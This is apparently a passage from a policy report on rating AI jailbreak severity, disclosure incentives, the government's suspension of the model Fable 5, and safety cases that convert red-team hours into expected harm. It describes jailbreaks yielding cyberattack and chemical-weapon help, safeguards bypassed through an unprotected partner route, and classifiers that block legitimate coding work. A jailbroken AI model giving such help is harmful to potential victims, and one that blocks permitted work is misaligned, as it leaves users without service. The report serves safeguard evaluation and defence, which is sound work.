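| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes many retries and skill with language models |
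| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of many needs the expertise the model was supposed to supply.

The rating of Amazon's bypass depends heavily on this first axis. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0, however simple or widely known it was. But if a government evaluator thought Fable 5 found the flaws somewhat faster than other models and gave the bypass one point for capability gain, the other axes would count too. Anthropic had described the bypass as relatively simple in its talks with the administration, and on its own scale simplicity makes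 a jailbreak more serious. Amazon reported the bypass two days after the release, which suggests it wasn't hard to find either.

Adding the scores can also give two very different jailbreaks the same level. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives slight help with many kinds of attack might score 1 for capability gain and 3 on every other axis, for a total of 10. One that gives expert-level help with a single target might score 4, 0, 3 and 3, which is also 10. Most people would worry more about the second if the target were a power grid.

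Anthropic's draft allows for this by treating the calculated level as a minimum that evaluators can raise but not lower. One suggested reason to raise it is that a jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. This makes the scale more sensible but leaves the most important cases to the evaluators' judgement.

### Log4Shell and the standard score for software flaws

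Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's level can change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software library that let outsiders run their own code on a server by getting it to log specially written text. The library's maintainers released a fix on 10 December 2021.

Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been high, because attackers would have learned of a way into a great many servers. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

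The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a base score from 0 to 10 for how badly an attacker could exploit it, whereas CJS rates how much a model adds by revealing the flaw. Log4Shell scored 10 on CVSS, and the security company Rapid7 still listed it at 10 in an analysis it updated in June 2026. That is reasonable, because an unpatched server is in as much danger as ever.

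A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Choosing those tools can be awkward, because if two companies release equally capable models in the same week and researchers jailbreak both, each company could claim that the jailbreak of its own model gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other. An evaluator could avoid this by comparing against what attackers could get before either release.

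The history of CVSS also shows why relying on one number is risky. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, points out that CVSS scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on them. According to the article, a jailbreak scale will probably have a similar gap, since the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

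### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale after a public dispute over one of its products, and the first axis closely follows the argument Anthropic made in that dispute. Measuring uplift is still reasonable, because uplift is what matters to most people who study misuse, and a scale that ignored it would rate every broken rule as serious. But a company that scores a jailbreak of its own model can keep the score at zero by finding that other tools could do what the jailbroken model did.

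Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers have an incentive not to admit to serious jailbreaks, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing and an admission hurts their reputation. Some give researchers no proper way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

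They support the CJS scale but want developers to publish their scoring rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to count the decision in published statistics. Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse to score reports and notify every affected company, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. FAR.AI tests models for developers and could well have a role in such a system, but that interest doesn't weaken the argument about incentives.

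Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. Its programme for reporting biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks still requires a confidentiality agreement.

The people who report jailbreaks may have interests too. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also competes in AI, so an outsider can't be sure whether its interests favored helping or hurting Anthropic. Neither the developer nor the finder should make the final judgment about how serious a bypass is. The developer still has to take part, because it can run the model with safeguards off and see what the technique would unlock. An independent body could then repeat the developer's tests, which would not take long with eight models and one exploit demonstration.

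### What a government needs to know before it acts

In June, the government acted about a day after Amazon called, and the joint review of the evidence took roughly the next two weeks. Acting first had some merit. If Fable 5 had been giving Mythos-level help to anyone who asked, two weeks of open access could have done great harm, while a suspension was easy to reverse. But the suspension also had drawbacks. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model when it went offline.

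CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs a standing process so that it can act quickly without guessing. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations on it, and test it on other companies' models. Trying variations would have addressed whether the technique could work for more dangerous tasks, a question Anthropic's comparison left open.

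CNAS proposes four axes. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, and "unlocks" (how dangerous the new output is) is close to its capability gain. Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in CJS, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one message from one that keeps working through a long conversation or agentic task. This difference is important for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps, and the UK AI Security Institute found it much easier to get single answers from Fable 5 than to get it to complete long tasks.

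The response would depend on the result. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only need to patch the flaw. For a more serious one, the government could ask the developer to limit access to users with a verified identity. The strongest measure would be to cut off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the jailbreak had already spread.

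A government would also want to know whether anyone hostile has the technique. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Amazon's jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. None of the severity scores would answer this question, which depends on intelligence and the developer's usage logs.

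### Adoption since June

Anthropic drafted CJS with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the company whose report started the dispute is helping to write the standard. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale, modeled on CVSS. Ferreira reports that the Forum's scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and its ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, so the idea now has broader support, but AI developers are still writing the rules for grading jailbreaks of their own models.

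In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework sets a level of severity at which the government would again restrict a model.

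## A safety case that turns red-team effort into a statement of remaining risk

A severity score rates a known bypass. Before releasing a model, a developer also has to allow for undiscovered bypasses and the people who might use them. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The definition comes from a British military standard, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies it to the misuse of AI models.

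An inability safety case rests on the model's lack of skill, so its main evidence is a low score with safeguards off. A control safety case is an argument that safeguards keep people from misusing a model that does have the skill. A safeguarded system's zero in a benign run is weak evidence for either.

### From a threat to hours of effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps. First, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists the safeguards, which should include measures that keep attackers out of the system and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence that the safeguards work, partly through outsiders. Fourth, it plans how to reassess them regularly. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

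That decision is hard because neither a success rate nor a number of hours shows how much harm to expect. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing pieces as a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the time an attacker needs as the measure and shows how a hypothetical developer could convert it into expected harm.

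Clymer and colleagues start with a specific attacker, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. Experts on that threat write a set of requests representing the help this attacker would want. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model could give meaningful help if it had no safeguards, so they cannot make an inability case.

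Red-teamers then try to get answers to the requests. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. An answer gets full credit only if it is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards. The developer combines these curves and extends them to estimate how long an attacker would need to get any given number of answers. If a red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, the curve would stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, while a series of narrow jailbreaks would make it climb slowly.

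Several rules make the test easier than a real attack, so that the estimated hours err on the low side. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, learn how good each answer is, and try again. A real novice needs particular answers and may discover a wrong one only after wasting time on it. The red-teamers should also be more skilled on average than the novices, earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and own no shares in the company. Apart from routine patching, the developer should not train its safeguards on the red-teamers' attacks. Anthropic's test with its automated attacker did not meet that last condition, because the company had trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on attacks from related programs.

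Red-teamers would get little testing done if they kept losing accounts to bans, so in the example they keep their accounts and get a notice whenever a real user would have been banned. For each notice, the developer adds the time needed to open a new account to the red-teamer's recorded time. A second team determines how long that takes by trying to get past the identity checks. If opening a new account takes six hours and an attack triggers four bans, the developer adds 24 hours to the time spent jailbreaking.

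### From hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages that chance over everybody who tries. The developer calculates R once for a world without the AI system and once for a world with the safeguarded system, and the difference is the uplift.

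In this risk model, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model would make three useful requests a day, or 60 in 20 days. If getting those 60 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and a novice who gives up sooner doesn't reach it.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the AI system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This leaves out people who have plenty of time but stop because they fear the police, so it probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Another is that attempts are independent, which becomes doubtful once attackers share a jailbreak.

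### A toy calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want to use a model for an attack. Of these, 10% would spend at least ten hours trying to get past the safeguards, and 1% would spend at least a hundred. Those who won't spend the required time give up. Everyone else gets past the safeguards, and 5% of them carry out a successful attack.

If the safeguards take ten hours to get past, the expected number of successful attacks a year is

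1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5

If they take a hundred hours, it is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

Both versions of the system could score zero in a benign run, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. If an attack causes $2 million in damage on average, the stronger safeguards would reduce the expected harm from $10 million a year to $1 million. The uplift is smaller than the total because some attacks would have succeeded without the AI system. If there were 0.2 such attacks a year, the stronger safeguards would reduce the uplift from 4.8 attacks a year to 0.3.

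Red-teaming measures only one of these inputs, the ten or hundred hours. The 5% is partly measurable, since capability evaluations show what the model can do and trials with volunteers show whether people can use its help. But nobody can test the final steps of a real attack, so experts have to estimate the rest. The number of would-be attackers, their patience and the damage are all guesses, which Clymer and colleagues would get by surveying experts on the threat.

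### How the answer moves with the guesses

| Change to one assumption | Successes a year at ten hours | Successes a year at a hundred hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 would-be attackers instead of 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 20% of those who get past succeed, instead of 5% | 20 | 2 |
| 3% would spend a hundred hours, instead of 1% | 5 | 1.5 |

A mistake about the number of attackers or their success rate changes both columns by the same proportion. The stronger safeguards still prevent nine attacks in ten, so a developer can use the model to compare two safeguards without knowing roughly how many attackers there are. But a mistake about attackers' patience does change the comparison. If 3% of people would spend a hundred hours, the stronger safeguards prevent only seven attacks in ten.

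Patience is also hard to guess because the expected number of successes depends on the most patient people. The toy numbers fit a pattern in which the share of people willing to continue is one divided by the number of hours. Suppose instead that 90% of the remaining people gave up every ten hours. The share at ten hours would still be 10%, but at a hundred hours it would be one in ten billion, and the expected number of successes would be practically zero. An expert who knew only how many people give up in the first ten hours could not tell these two patterns apart.

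Even the measured input can give a misleading estimate if the developer uses only its average. Suppose half the attackers need ten hours and the other half need 190, perhaps because the first group knows a useful technique. The average is still a hundred hours, but under the simple pattern the expected number of successes is about 2.6 a year, five times the original estimate. The developer therefore has good reason to keep a separate curve for each red-teamer.

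Errors in the guesses also multiply. If the number of attackers, the share willing to spend a hundred hours and the success rate are each too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 13.5 successes a year instead of 0.5. A developer whose limit was one a year would have released a system far above that limit. Choosing a pessimistic value for every guess avoids this mistake but can make a reasonably safe system look unacceptable, a risk Clymer and colleagues describe as "crying wolf". They call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think such a model is generally more helpful than none.

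The calculation is most useful for comparing safeguards and finding which guess matters most. A developer that reports the expected harm as a single figure should also give the range.

### Monitoring and response time

A safeguard that takes a hundred hours to break before release may take minutes to break afterwards if somebody publishes a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have made their safeguards more robust but attackers still succeed at a high rate. A safety case therefore has to cover what the developer does after a safeguard fails.

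The hypothetical developer in the example keeps red-teaming while the model is in use. It pays a bounty for jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any it finds. If its forecast shows risk rising above the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, a deadline that Clymer and colleagues say is arbitrary.

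The toy example shows how much response time could matter. If a published jailbreak reduced the required effort to almost nothing and all 1,000 people got past the safeguards, 5% of them, or 50 people, would succeed over a full year.

| Time until the developer closes the jailbreak | Expected successes in that year |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak published | 0.5 |
| Three days | 0.9 |
| One month | 4.6 |
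| Never | 50 |

If the response takes a month, about nine tenths of the year's expected successes come from that month. Cutting the response time to three days would prevent more attacks than making the safeguards unbreakable for the rest of the year.

The table assumes that people can finish an attack while the jailbreak still works. But the developer can interrupt an attack that needs months of help from the model. Clymer and colleagues simulated this case by letting a universal jailbreak appear partway through a deployment. With their example inputs, three months passed before the risk exceeded the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If news of it attracted many, the developer would have less time.

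A month would be too slow for many cyberattacks, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question. The US government's investigators needed less than 12 hours to get an attack plan from each chatbot they tested. When Fable 5 was suspended in June, it went offline about a day after Amazon called officials and returned with a new classifier two and a half weeks later. A developer that promises to respond within a day or two must be willing to withdraw the model, because a proper fix may take much longer.

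### Why a better score may not make the system safer

Wu, Zhang and Yu objected in September 2026 that better local safeguard scores do not support stronger claims about a deployed system. A classifier can get better at blocking a test set, for example, while attackers reach the model by another route.

In the toy example, suppose the developer improves its main classifier so that getting past it takes a hundred hours instead of ten, a tenfold improvement in the classifier's score. The developer also offers the model through a partner's service, which still runs the old classifier. If every attacker knows about the partner, the expected number of successes stays at five. If half of them know, it falls only to 2.75.

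Something similar happened in Anthropic's first classifier bounty, when a deployment bug let flagged text through.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes a related mistake, which is crediting one safeguard with another's effect. The study tested biology assistants built on commercial models with extra controls added. Two of the setups seemed good at separating hazardous requests from legitimate ones. When the researchers examined each layer, they attributed 55.3 percentage points of this effect to the model provider's own blocking, and −4.3 and 0.0 points to the two added controls. A company that moved those controls to a model with weaker blocking would probably have lost the protection. The researchers recommend evaluating the whole route by which users reach the model, rather than only the control that the test is meant to assess.

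A safety case answers part of the objection because it makes the developer state every step between the test score and the claim about the deployed system, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see which step to challenge. In the example, the developer has to argue that the test requests represent what attackers would ask for, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use, and that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. It also has to argue that no other kind of misuse could push the risk above the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A better red-team result would not support any of these claims.

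But the claims still need evidence, and Clymer and colleagues rely mainly on expert assessment as evidence that the requests are representative, that other threats can be set aside, and that the guesses in the harm calculation are cautious enough. If the experts overlooked the partner's service, the safety case would contain the same error as the classifier's score and make it more convincing. The objection therefore still applies wherever a developer has not tested the complete system.

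Assuming a lone novice attacker also limits what the example can support. That assumption is reasonable for some biological threats, but skilled criminal groups and governments carry out many cyberattacks.

### What to put in a residual-risk statement

Few people will read a full safety case, and some developers do not commit to writing one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 25% on proof that its deployment safeguards would be sufficient. The framework listed ways to assess safeguards, including red-teaming that measures success for a given amount of resources, but it did not commit the company to using them and left the judgement to an internal advisory group. A shorter residual-risk statement would at least let outsiders see what the company had tested.

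The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice contains similar requirements. Companies that sign the code have to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. They must describe the safeguards and their limitations, justify accepting the remaining risk, and state foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

A sound statement of remaining risk starts with the date of the test and the exact version of the system, including the model, classifiers and fallback settings. It then gives the score with safeguards off. If a company considers that score too sensitive to publish, it could instead disclose whether the model crossed a threshold set in advance, which is the minimum Bowen and colleagues recommend.

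The next items are the attacker models the testers tried, how much effort each attacker made, and why each one stopped. The reason for stopping matters because a team that gives up after a hundred hours has shown only that it would need more than a hundred hours to find a jailbreak, while a team that finds one at that point has measured how long it took. A developer that averages the two kinds of result together will get the wrong answer.

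*False Floors* (2026) is a good model for reporting failed attacks. The study tested four policy settings meant to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions, and none of 130 attack episodes succeeded. A slightly more cautious formula than 3/n gives an upper bound of 2.8% on the attack success rate. But many episodes were repeats, and the study concludes that only ten were informative, which raises the bound to 30.8%. It also states that nobody tried an adaptive attack and that it did not measure how often the settings blocked legitimate work.

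The statement should also list successful attacks, sorted by severity, much as Common Criteria evaluators list residual vulnerabilities. If a company leaves out successful attacks it considers minor, readers can't check that judgment.

The statement should also include the safeguards' false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests they block. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends publishing this rate for harmless prompts alongside performance on shared tests. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, the upper confidence bounds on this rate for the two setups that had seemed selective were 51.8% and 40.9% of comparable harmless requests, well above the study's limit of 20%. Without those figures, a reader might have taken the setups' good separation scores as a reason to deploy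 them.

The safety case ends with a list of the routes that nobody tested and the events that would void the result. The developer should specify these events in advance, because once a new jailbreak appears or a classifier changes, it will be tempted to argue that the change makes no difference.

### Fable 5's "no progress" result, rewritten

The table turns Anthropic's launch claim into a residual-risk statement, using the results the company published for the launch version.

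| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System and date | Claude Fable 5 with its launch safeguards, 9 June 2026, fallback to Opus 4.8 off |
| Safeguards-off score | The same model built a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials and reproduced 83.8% of CyberGym flaws |
| Benign run | No progress on four cyber tests |
| Attackers tried | A partner with 30 public jailbreaks, an automated adaptive attacker, private bounty participants, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute |
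| Effort and stopping rule | Single requests for the public jailbreaks; up to 400 turns per automated run; 2,000 bounty submissions on a short schedule; a little over two days for the institute, which was still changing its attack at launch |
| Successes by severity | None for the public jailbreaks or the bounty. The automated attacker completed 5% of mostly simple tasks. The institute got answers to single requests and parts of longer tasks. No agreed severity scale existed |
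| Results on a stand-in | Contractors built a Firefox exploit with a similarly guarded Opus 4.8, after five days adapting an earlier attack |
| False-positive cost | The safeguards blocked every ProgramBench task and interrupted 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials |
| Routes with no published result | The contractors' attack on Fable 5 itself, cyber tests with fallback on, and an attack spread over several accounts |
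| What would void the result | A change to the model, probe, classifier or blocking policy, or a universal jailbreak that becomes public |

The most important point for a reader in a hurry would be that Fable 5 made no progress on four cyber tests when nobody attacked its safeguards, but experts who did attack them got it through parts of longer malicious tasks in about two days. This is less reassuring than the launch claim but much more useful to somebody deciding how closely to watch for misuse.

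The table has no row for the expected number of successful attacks. Two days of unfinished work by experts is not enough to draw a curve of effort against success, and the published tests do not show how quickly Anthropic would have banned a real attacker.

The statement would also have expired on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned with an additional classifier. Anthropic could have based a new statement partly on the US government's tests of the changed safeguards, but it would have needed to repeat the coding tests to update its estimate of the effect of false positives.
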